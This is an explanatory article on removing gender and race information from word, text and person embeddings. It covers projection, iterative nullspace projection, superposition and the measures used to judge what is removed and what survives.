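# Removing bias from vector representations: what other information survives, and whether the result can still be interpreted and audited

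## Embeddings, protected attributes and the aims of debiasing

An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that a machine-learning system uses to represent something, such as a word, a document, a photograph or a person. Programs then compare, rank and classify these lists instead of the things themselves. The numbers usually come from large collections of human text and records, and they contain information about protected attributes, which are properties such as gender and race that should not affect a search result or a hiring score. Debiasing means changing the numbers so that later programs can no longer infer the protected attribute from them.

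Any such change raises the questions of what else it removes and whether anyone can still check the result. The same few hundred numbers encode gender together with occupation, tone, family relations and much else, so an edit aimed at gender may damage the other information. A person learns no more from looking at the edited numbers than from looking at the originals, so checking depends on tools, which have their own weaknesses.

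### Words, texts and people as vectors

The simplest way to represent a word numerically is a list with one slot for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's slot and 0 in all the others. Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, puts the length of such a list at about 100,000 or more for most languages. The lists for any two different words are equally far apart. Embeddings shorten the list to a few hundred numbers. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe compute these numbers from co-occurrence, or how often each word appears near each other word in a large body of text, so words with similar neighbours get similar lists.

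A whole text can also be represented by a single vector. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compares nine embedding models, covering the usual methods, on short biographies from job applications. Some models average the fixed vectors of all the words. Others use a transformer such as BERT, a network that computes a vector for each word from its context, and average those vectors. The newest, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3, produce one vector for the passage directly. Image networks similarly turn pixels into vectors, so that pictures with similar content have similar vectors. A person can also be represented by a vector without using a network. *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes* (Bower, Niss and colleagues, 2018) uses criminal-justice records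 in which each defendant's vector consists of their age, earlier offences and type of charge.

A list of numbers is also an arrow from the origin to a point in space, and this is what makes comparison possible. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. When people say that an embedding places "nurse" nearer to "she" than to "he", they usually mean that the cosine between "nurse" and "she" is larger than the cosine between "nurse" and "he".

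### How gender comes to lie along a direction

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives another arrow, and in many embeddings it is close to the arrow from "king" to "queen". Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this from the word counts. They treat each word as a bundle of two-way attributes (feminine or masculine, royal or not, noun or adjective) and assume that each attribute affects a word's surroundings independently of the others. Successful embedding algorithms in effect approximate the quantity

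$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

which is the logarithm of how much more often words *i* and *j* occur together than chance would produce. If the attributes act independently, the ratio is a product with one factor per attribute, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. Switching a word from masculine to feminine then changes only the gender term, and changes it in the same way whether the word was "king" or "man". Vectors that reproduce these sums must shift by the same step in both cases.

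The account also fits the otherwise odd observation that the pattern survives when researchers delete from the data every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart. The direction depends on how each word occurs with the rest of the vocabulary, so "king" and "queen" never have to appear together.

In real embeddings the steps are only roughly parallel. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe vectors solved 75% of the puzzles in one analogy test and under 30% in a larger one. They conclude that calling a concept a direction has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. For example, researchers have found gender directions in the final layer of the language model LLaMA2 7B, while days of the week form a circle in other models. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) reports an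 objection from 2020 that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. The protected direction is therefore best understood as the line along which the attribute varies most clearly, which may not contain all the information about the attribute.

### The gender direction of 2016

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, turned this regularity into a debiasing method. They used a word2vec embedding of 3 million words and phrases from Google News, which represents each one with 300 numbers. They computed the difference between the words in each of ten pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and used principal component analysis to find the line along which these differences vary most. This line accounted for most of the variation, far more than the best line does for ten random vectors, and they took it as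 the gender direction.

Occupations fell between "she" and "he" in a stereotypical order, with homemaker, nurse and receptionist toward the "she" end and maestro, skipper and philosopher toward the "he" end. The order agreed moderately with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is (a rank correlation of 0.51). It agreed much better with the order in a GloVe embedding of web pages (0.81), so the stereotypes are unlikely to be specific to Google News or to one algorithm.

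For each word that ought to be neutral, the remedy deleted the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction. A second adjustment put pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at equal distance from every neutral word. Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit, and 6% afterwards. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

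The analogy in the title depends on a rule in the standard code. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the code forbids any answer that repeats an input word. When they lifted the rule, the answer for "woman" was "computer programmer", the same as for "man". Innocent analogies depend on the rule too. Without it, accuracy on the usual test fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the code returned an input word, such as "king" instead of "queen". The procedure behind the 19% and 6% figures also excludes neutral answers, because it gives a pair like doctor–doctor a score of zero. Those percentages therefore describe only the pairs the procedure produced, and do not show how often a stereotype would score higher than a neutral answer. Nissim and colleagues do not doubt that embeddings encode human bias, and the evidence from occupations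 does not use analogies.

### Stereotypes and legitimate associations

"Queen" is closer to "woman" than to "man", which is legitimate because being female is part of what the word means. The same is true of "matriarch", and of "father" with "man". "Nurse" and "receptionist" are also closer to "she" than to "he", but this is a stereotype, because neither job is defined by gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the stereotypes and keep the associations that come from definitions, and most later work shares this aim.

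Gender associations that come from a word's definition and those that come from stereotype lie along the same direction in the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition (waitress, menswear) and words that are gendered by stereotype (sewing, football). They guessed each word's gender from whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he", and were right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. A word's position on the gender direction is therefore almost no help in deciding whether to change its vector. People have to decide which words to change, and some of those choices are subjective. For example, the profession of nursing is open to anyone while nursing a baby is not, but a word2vec embedding has one vector for both senses of "nursing".

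Links between two neutral words need the same judgement. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but their similarity comes from their subject matter, and a good edit would preserve it. "Receptionist", however, is closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender.

A further complication is that studies of "gender" in newer language models do not all examine the same thing. Lee and colleagues contrast work on whether a vector can turn "king" into "queen" with work on sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". A direction fitted to nouns such as "king" and "queen" may or may not capture the stereotype about nurses.

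### Probes and covariance

Whether an attribute can be read from a vector depends on the predictor used to read it. The simplest is a linear predictor, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. A probe is a predictor that researchers train only to recover an attribute from a representation, using many vectors labeled with the correct answers. Many probes are linear, but they need not be.

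Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used a small neural network as their probe on 24,000 synthetic CVs, with equal numbers of men and women. From the biography vector and a few structured CV features, it recovered gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the embedding model. Removing names, pronouns and titles lowered its accuracy to between 74.5% and 80.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Averaged GloVe vectors, a technique from 2014, gave 75.7%, and the larger of OpenAI's two models gave 80.2%. The leak was therefore already present in early embeddings, and better models have, if anything, made it slightly worse.

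Covariance is the other basic tool. The covariance of two quantities is the average, over all cases, of the product of their deviations from their respective averages. It is positive when the quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when there is no straight-line trend. Many debiasing methods aim for zero covariance between the protected attribute and every number in the vector. Bower and colleagues seek this among people who are alike in their permissible attributes, the characteristics that a decision may properly use.

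An embedding can have zero covariance with a protected attribute and still allow a nonlinear predictor to recover it. Suppose some number in the vector is 0 for every man, +1 for half the women and −1 for the other half. Its covariance with gender is zero, and a linear predictor using only this number cannot separate the two groups, but a predictor that squares the number first separates them perfectly.

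### Why people edit the vectors

Bower and colleagues place their work among several approaches to fairness, which include correcting the data before any model learns from it and correcting the outputs of a finished model. Correcting outputs is attractive when one model makes one decision, but word embeddings are used in many different tasks. Bolukbasi and colleagues list document ranking, sentiment analysis, question retrieval and CV parsing among the uses that existed by 2016, and correcting the vectors affects all of these uses at once.

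In their hypothetical example of the harm, someone searches for a computer science doctoral student, and two web pages differ only in the names John and Mary. The embedding places computing terms nearer to male names, so John's page ranks higher. Something similar happens in search systems that compare a query's vector with each document's vector. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) starts from the finding that such systems often score male versions of a document higher than female or neutral ones. It traces the gender signal back to the input embeddings. The signal then passes through components that also match search terms, which makes it hard to remove gender without affecting relevance.

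Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much bias a representation can pass on. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, turned the documents into vectors, and left out gender as a variable. To the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, they added an average of *b* points for men and subtracted *b* for women, and then trained a model on the distorted scores. For a model that learns these scores perfectly, the gap between the male and female versions of the same application is

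$$\text{gap} = \text{baseline} + 2b \times 0.91$$

where 0.91 measures how strongly the vectors reveal which version is which (1 would be complete, 0 not at all). The baseline was −0.64, a slight tilt against men. With *b* at 2.5, the largest value they tried, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points, and the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to practically nothing. If the vectors had revealed nothing about gender, the second term would have vanished however unfair the scores were.

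However, editing the vectors does not equalize error rates in every later decision. Bower and colleagues removed race from the criminal-justice records and trained a model to predict reoffending. When they flagged the riskiest fifth of people, the gap between white and African-American defendants in missed reoffenders shrank from 19 percentage points to 4, and accuracy fell by only one point. When they flagged the riskier half, the gap in false alarms reversed, with rates going from 22% for white and 40% for African-American defendants before the edit to 42% and 27% after it.

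### Three meanings of "interpretable"

"Interpretable" can mean three things when applied to a debiased representation, and a representation can be interpretable in one sense but not in another.

One question about interpretability is whether a person can tell what a dimension or direction stands for. In a crude code that gives each word its own dimension, every dimension has a name. Dev describes losing those names as a tradeoff of compact embeddings, where nobody can say what the 47th of 300 numbers encodes. Directions can be easier to interpret than dimensions. For example, the line from "he" to "she" gets its meaning from the words at its ends.

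They may instead be asking whether a probe's result can be taken at face value. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe's success shows that the information can be decoded, though the model may never use it, and a failure may only mean that the probe was too weak. Neither result justifies the common inferences described in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that success proves a representation encodes a property well and that failure proves the property is absent. The ambiguity of failure is a particular problem for debiasing, where a failed probe is the result people hope for.

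Another aim may be to let someone trace a decision made from the vectors to reasons. For this purpose, Isley and colleagues replaced the text vectors with 396 measures that admissions staff consider relevant, such as coursework, work experience and the content of reference letters, and had a language model rate each application on them. Every dimension has a name, and a reviewer can see which ones raised or lowered a score. The measures still reveal a little about gender. A predictor using them had an AUROC of 61.7%, where 50% is chance. AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. The ordinary text vectors gave 99.6%, or 81.3% after the researchers stripped gender cues from the documents.

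Tracing a decision to a feature can still leave it unclear why the model uses that feature. Amazon abandoned a hiring model that marked down CVs containing words like "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that the model learned from biased hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that the same penalty could arise from fair decisions, if the representation left out a job-relevant feature correlated with gender and the model used the gendered words as a proxy for it. The penalty looks the same in both cases, but biased decisions call for better labels, while a missing feature calls for a fuller representation.

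## What projection removes along with the protected direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues debiased a word by deleting the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction. This operation is an orthogonal projection, and many later methods build on it. If *w* is the word's vector and *g* is the protected direction, with length 1, the edited vector is

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

The dot product *w·g* measures how far the word vector extends along *g*, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Each edited vector has as many numbers as the original, but all the edited vectors lie in a space with one fewer dimension (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020, *OSCAR*). The projection also removes anything else the embedding stored along *g*.

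### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate measures gender and the second measures everything else, so the gender direction is *g* = (1, 0). One word has the vector *a* = (0.6, 0.8) and another has *b* = (−0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product, −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28.

Suppose the protected direction *g* is (1, 0), and the words *a* and *b* have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting each word's component along *g* leaves (0, 0.8) for both. The vectors are now identical, so no later program can use them to tell the words apart. This is the intended result if the words are two occupations that differed only in their stereotype, but if they are "uncle" and "aunt", the embedding has lost the difference in their meaning.

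Projection can also make words less similar. In three dimensions, with gender as the first coordinate, the vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.36, which comes entirely from their shared gender component. Projection reduces it to 0. This is the right outcome for "receptionist" and "softball", whose similarity comes mostly from gender. But Dev and colleagues object that projection also alters the legitimate association between "pregnant" and "mother".

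Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Null It Out* that projection changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their gender components. In the first example, the two words were 1.2 apart and differed only along *g*, so the distance fell to zero. Two words with equal gender components stay exactly the same distance apart. The limit does not apply to cosines, which search and ranking programs commonly use. In the three-dimensional example, the pair's cosine drops from 0.36 to 0 even though the distance stays the same.

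### How much of another direction survives

Suppose a vector *u* of length 1 represents some property that users want to keep, and its cosine with *g* is *r*. Projection subtracts a piece of length *r* at right angles to what remains, so by Pythagoras's theorem

$$\|u'\|^2 = 1 - r^2$$

At *r* = 0.6, as for the word *a* above, 64% of the squared length survives. At *r* = 0.9, 19% survives, and at *r* = 1, none does. The sign of *r* doesn't matter, so a property pointing directly away from the protected direction disappears as completely as one pointing along it.

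Projecting out the gender direction removes very little of most other properties. Two directions chosen at random in a 300-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 1/300, so the direction for a property unrelated to gender would typically lose about 0.3% of its squared length. Properties whose directions lie close to the gender direction lose more.

The rule describes only length. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) applies it to pairs of features in a small network and cautions that it does not predict how many errors a later program will make. A program trained on the edited vectors can scale a shortened component back up, unless other variation obscures it. An oblique projection can remove *g* and keep *u* at full length, unless the two lie on the same line, but it stretches other vectors.

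### Iterative nullspace projection

Removing one direction is often not enough to hide the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 most male-leaning and 7,500 most female-leaning words in a GloVe embedding, measured along the line from "he" to "she". After they removed ten directions, each the difference between the vectors for a pair of words such as "woman" and "man", a linear classifier could still tell the two groups apart with 80.7% accuracy. Other directions correlate with the he–she line closely enough for a classifier to recover the labels, and people would struggle to list them all.

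Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds these directions from the data:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the vectors. With two groups, the probe's weights form a single vector, which gives the direction along which it separates them.
2. Project that direction out of every vector, using the formula above.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors, project out its direction, and repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the larger group.

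The name comes from the nullspace of a probe, the set of vectors for which the probe's weighted sum is zero. Each projection moves all the data into the nullspace of the latest probe. Removing ten directions found this way lowered accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ten chosen by hand. After 35 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

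Each round removes another dimension. After the first projection, no vector extends along the first probe's direction, so the second probe cannot use that direction to distinguish the groups. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under standard training conditions, the second probe's weights are at right angles to the first's. With two groups, 35 rounds reduce a 300-dimensional space to 265 dimensions, and a vector with no particular relation to the removed directions loses on average 35/300, or about 12%, of its squared length. A probe that sorts cases into three or more groups has several weight vectors, so each round can remove several dimensions.

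*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes how the vectors shrink with every round of projection and, after enough rounds, become zero, leaving no information about gender or anything else. The user therefore has to decide when to stop. In a test on classifying the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, Ravfogel and colleagues found that accuracy fell little for about 180 rounds and faster after that.

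### Losing gender and losing dimensions

INLP's side effects could come from removing gender or simply from removing many dimensions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) separated these two possible causes by finding a way to remove gender in one step. They averaged the vectors of male-leaning words and of female-leaning words separately, then projected out the difference between the two averages. With two groups, this single projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds.

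Projecting out the difference between the groups' averages can remove so much in one step because the averages use all the words. The projection makes the averages coincide, so every number in the vector then has zero covariance with the group label. The original INLP experiment used a support vector machine, which sets its direction mainly by the words near the boundary between the groups, so the bulk of each group can remain separable after the projection. The weakness of using averages is that a few extreme words can skew them.

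INLP changed the rest of the embedding much more than the single projection did. Ravfogel and colleagues had listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after INLP, and judged the changes harmless. Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted the changes and found that INLP had replaced 43 of the 120 neighbours, while the single projection replaced 8. Many of INLP's replacements are reasonable. The neighbours of "couch" went from *sofa, sitting, bed* to *sofa, couches, loveseat*, which is arguably an improvement. But a user who relied on the old neighbours would notice that more than a third of them were gone.

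First names changed much more. INLP replaced 56 of the 66 neighbours of 22 names, while the single projection replaced 24. The neighbours of "Robert" had been *Richard, William, James*, and the nearest became *Pattinson*. The neighbours of "Sophia" changed from *Anna, Lydia, Julia* to *Hagia, Antipolis, Topkapi*, which come from place names. These vectors were apparently similar largely because they belonged to men's or women's names. Without that information, each name's nearest neighbours became words that appear next to it in text. Of the single projection's 24 new neighbours, 14 were still first names, so much of the disruption was avoidable.

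INLP also unexpectedly raised the correlation between the embedding's similarity scores and human judgements on SimLex-999, a standard test, from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that gender had been distorting the scores. To check this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied their single gender projection, which gave 0.385 on its own, and then added 34 projections along random directions, which gave 0.478 on average. Using 35 random projections without the gender projection gave 0.447. Most of the gain therefore comes from having fewer dimensions, whatever those dimensions contained. Random projections after the gender projection also reproduced much of INLP's additional effect on WEAT bias scores.

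Results differ when the vectors feed a trained classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP with 300 probes to BERT vectors of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used one projection for each of the 28 professions and also got 75.2%, compared with 74.7% when they ran INLP. The additional directions INLP removes therefore seem to have lowered accuracy very little, and most of the loss came with removing the directions that separate men from women within professions. INLP did narrow the gap between the sexes somewhat more, by 64% compared with 52%.

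### Superposition

Removing a dimension that stores gender may also remove other information, because a representation can have more features than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being royal or being a verb, that the representation encodes as a direction.

A 300-dimensional space can hold only 300 directions at exact right angles to one another. If the angles may deviate slightly, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. But features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, so when one is present, the others appear faintly present too. A network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Two overlapping features then rarely occur together, and a nonlinear step can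 filter out the faint false signals.

Elhage and colleagues showed this with a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition can occur in word embeddings too.

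In an antipodal pair the cosine is −1, so the rule above leaves nothing of either feature when someone projects out the other.

### Two features on one line

Samanta and colleagues tested this case with small autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a shorter vector and then reconstruct the input from it. Each input had 16 features, and each compressed vector had four numbers. Each feature was present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, with a size between 0.2 and 1. The researchers fixed the directions of two features, A and B, to be opposite, and trained 30 models from different random starting points.

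Each vector's position along the shared line is the size of B minus the size of A. The network can still output both features because its output stage replaces negative numbers with zero, so the B output responds when the difference is positive and the A output can respond when it is negative. When both features are present, they partly cancel, and some combinations become impossible to distinguish.

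| | AUROC for detecting B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| B's direction projected out | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Output stage trained to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Projecting out B's direction reduced detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A. The edited networks had lost A too, since they did no better on it than a network that always answered zero. Such a network would have an expected error of about 0.041, given how often A occurs and how large it is. LEACE, a linear edit designed to change the vectors as little as possible, had nearly the same effect. Samanta and colleagues do not count this as a failure of LEACE, which guarantees that linear predictors cannot recover B but not that every other feature survives.

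In the last row of the table, the researchers instead left the vectors alone and trained only the output stage to suppress B. A was unharmed, but B was still in the vectors, where a linear probe detected it with an AUROC of 0.867. Restoring a single number in the output stage to its old value brought the B output back to 0.820. When A and B lie on one line, a linear edit to the vectors removes both, while an edit to the output stage hides B but leaves it in the vectors.

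### From toy networks to large models

The algebra in this experiment applies to models of any size. If a large model stored a protected attribute and a useful feature on the same line, no linear edit could remove the first and keep the second. A toy network can demonstrate this conflict clearly because researchers know exactly what each feature is and where it lies, but it can't show how often the conflict arises in language models. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Samanta and colleagues leave tests on real models to future work.

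Even in toy networks, opposite pairs are not inevitable. Samanta and colleagues ran 1,200 further models that could choose their own directions. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs when they occurred independently, and in 48% when they never occurred together. (The change also made each feature somewhat rarer, so the increase may not be due to the lack of overlap alone.)

Large language models appear to use superposition, but with much smaller overlaps. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These models represent tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments) in at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared cosine between token vectors is roughly proportional to one over the number of dimensions. If it were 1/4,000 in a model with 4,000 dimensions,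 projecting out one token's direction would remove an average of 0.025% of another token vector's squared length. This average is a poor guide to the overlap between gender and occupation, which are related in the training text and may lie much closer together than two arbitrary tokens.

Sparse autoencoders provide some evidence of opposite directions in real models. These networks rewrite a representation as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found many nearly opposite pairs among the most frequently active features for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). They interpret each pair as two halves of one line that the model uses, so these are not clear cases of two unrelated features sharing a direction. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a blinded audit of two-sided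 features in small language models. Pushing along the two sides had opposite effects on the model, but a judge could rarely name opposite meanings for them.

Sparse autoencoders can also hide the fact that two features lie on the same line. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network in which two features pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998), and the sparse autoencoder learned one entry for both. The entry was active whenever the first feature was present and never for the second. Someone who checked only whether the directions matched would have counted both features as found, and might have deleted the entry's direction without realizing that the second feature also depended on it.

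The best evidence that overlap matters outside toy networks comes from work on a different problem. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, wanted trained image, face and speaker classifiers to forget certain classes, such as particular people, and to go on recognizing the rest. They prove that any fixed linear map that makes the forgotten classes indistinguishable from one another must disturb the remaining classifier by at least

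$$\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i\,\rho_i$$

Here the θ's are the angles between the directions to be deleted and the directions that the remaining classifier reads, and each ρ measures how heavily the classifier relies on the direction concerned. The squared cosine is the *r*² of the rule above, now summed over several directions. (The formula assumes that the data vary equally in all directions, which rescaling can arrange.)

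This prediction matched the measured damage on all five datasets, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. Deleting the same number of random directions did far less damage, so the damage came mainly from overlap, not from the number of dimensions lost. The directions that distinguished the forgotten classes lay almost entirely among those the classifier needed for the other classes.

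Cai and colleagues avoid much of this loss by applying the projection mainly to inputs that the classifier assigns to a class it should forget. When they removed ten speakers from a voice classifier, a new linear probe recognized the remaining speakers with 92.4% accuracy, versus 80.9% when they projected every input. The probe could not recognize the ten removed speakers in either case. The method works because most inputs contain nothing to delete. It would be harder to use for debiasing, since nearly every CV or biography carries some signal of the writer's gender.

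## How removal and retention are measured

Evaluating a debiasing edit requires measuring both how much information about the protected attribute remains in the vectors and how much other information survives. Removal measures include direct bias, the WEAT score and probe performance. Retention measures compare the edited vectors with the originals or test how well the edited vectors perform on a task.

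### Direct bias

When a word's vector has length 1, its cosine with the protected direction *g* is its length along that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues average this length over a set *N* of words that ought to be neutral:

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

The absolute value stops a word that leans female from cancelling one that leans male, and the exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. For three words with cosines of 0.2, −0.1 and 0, direct bias is 0.1 when *c* is 1 and 2/3 when *c* is 0, because with *c* = 0 every word with a nonzero cosine counts in full. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, direct bias with *c* = 1 was 0.08. Random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05, so the average is not far above chance, even though the occupations at the two extremes closely match gender stereotypes.

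For similarity between two neutral words, Bolukbasi and colleagues use a second formula, which gives the share of the similarity that disappears with the gender component:

$$\beta(w,v) = \frac{w \cdot v - \cos(w_\perp, v_\perp)}{w \cdot v}$$

Here *w*⊥ and *v*⊥ are the vectors after projection. The 67% figure for "receptionist" and "softball" is their β. For the vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), β is 1 because projection reduces their cosine from 0.36 to 0.

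Both formulas depend on a good estimate of *g*. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case where principal component analysis returns the wrong axis. The two groups of words differ consistently along one axis, but the pairs vary more along another, and the analysis returns the second. A word that lies entirely along the axis separating the groups then has a direct bias of zero.

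### WEAT

The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs four lists of words and no estimated direction. In the example in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), the target lists are *X* (math, algebra, geometry, calculus) and *Y* (poetry, literature, symphony, sculpture). The attribute lists are *A*, with male words such as "man" and "he", and *B*, with female words such as "woman" and "she". Each target word gets an association score, its average cosine with the male words minus its average cosine with the female words:

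$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the two target lists:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w,A,B)}$$

The effect size *d* runs from −2 to 2, and a positive value here means that mathematics leans male relative to the arts. Suppose two mathematics words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words have −0.06 and −0.10. The averages differ by 0.16 and the standard deviation is about 0.082, so *d* is 1.94. If an edit shrank all four associations to a tenth of their size, *d* would still be 1.94, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

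A permutation test checks whether the difference could be due to chance by reshuffling the target words between the two lists and counting how often a random split gives a larger difference. Some lists are very short for this test. Dev and colleagues, for example, compare three male-stereotyped occupations with three female-stereotyped ones, and six words can be split into two equal lists in only 20 ways.

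Dev and colleagues also ran the test on random lists of words. Over 1,000 trials, the scores averaged 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Unedited GloVe vectors scored 1.768 for occupations, more than five standard deviations above that average, and 0.535 for words about work and home. If the random scores follow a normal curve, about one in ten would be at least as far from zero as 0.535.

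A low score is also weak evidence that bias is absent. If each target list has one word with an association of 0.3 and one with −0.1, *d* is zero even though none of the four words is neutral.

### Probes and description length

Probe accuracy is the share of cases for which a probe predicts the right group, and it means little unless compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. If 85% of the people in a dataset are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is 85% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem because it compares the scores within pairs of one woman and one man. Suppose a probe gives two women scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two men scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that gives everyone the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the mix of men and women.

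Neither measure shows how easily the probe learned the attribute. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this in bits. They imagine a sender who knows all the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. A probe that predicts the labels well lets the sender transmit them in a shorter message. If the probe gives label *y* the probability *p(y|x)* for vector *x*, the labels cost

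$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits. Without a probe, *n* labels with *K* possible values cost *n* log₂ *K* bits, so the genders of 1,000 people, coded as two categories, cost 1,000 bits. A probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 lowers the cost to about 0.15 bits per label.

The receiver does not have the trained probe, however, and the message must make up for that. In the *online code*, it does so in stages:

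1. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe.
2. Both sides train the same probe on that block.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until no labels remain.

In an example with 1,000 gender labels, the first 100 take one bit each to encode. With embedding A, a probe trained on those 100 gives each remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, so all 1,000 labels take about 237 bits. With embedding B, the probe gives only 0.6 for the next 400 labels and reaches 0.9 for the last 500, so the total is about 471 bits. The final probes are equally good, but gender is harder to learn from B. Researchers often report compression, which is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with one. It is 4.2 for A and 2.1 for B, and debiasing should bring it down towards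 1.

Voita and Titov tested the method on vectors from ELMo, an early language model. One probe learned real parts of speech, and another learned tags randomly assigned to words. In the model's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), because a large probe can memorize each word's tag. Measured by description length, the random tags were harder to learn, as expected, at 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

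The variational code, another version, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Voita and Titov found that the variational and online codes agree, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the online code gave much tighter estimates.

### Similarity, displacement and neighbours

The oldest retention measures are general tests of an embedding's quality. In a word-similarity test, people rate how alike the words in each pair are, and the score is the rank correlation between their ratings and the cosine similarities of the words' vectors. An analogy test measures how often vector arithmetic solves puzzles such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?"

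Other measures compare the vectors before and after the edit. Mean displacement is the average distance that the vectors move:

$$\mathrm{MVD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|v_i - v_i'\|$$

Neighbour overlap is the share of a word's *k* nearest neighbours that are still among its *k* nearest neighbours after bias is removed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured an overlap for random words of 64% after INLP and 93% after their single projection.

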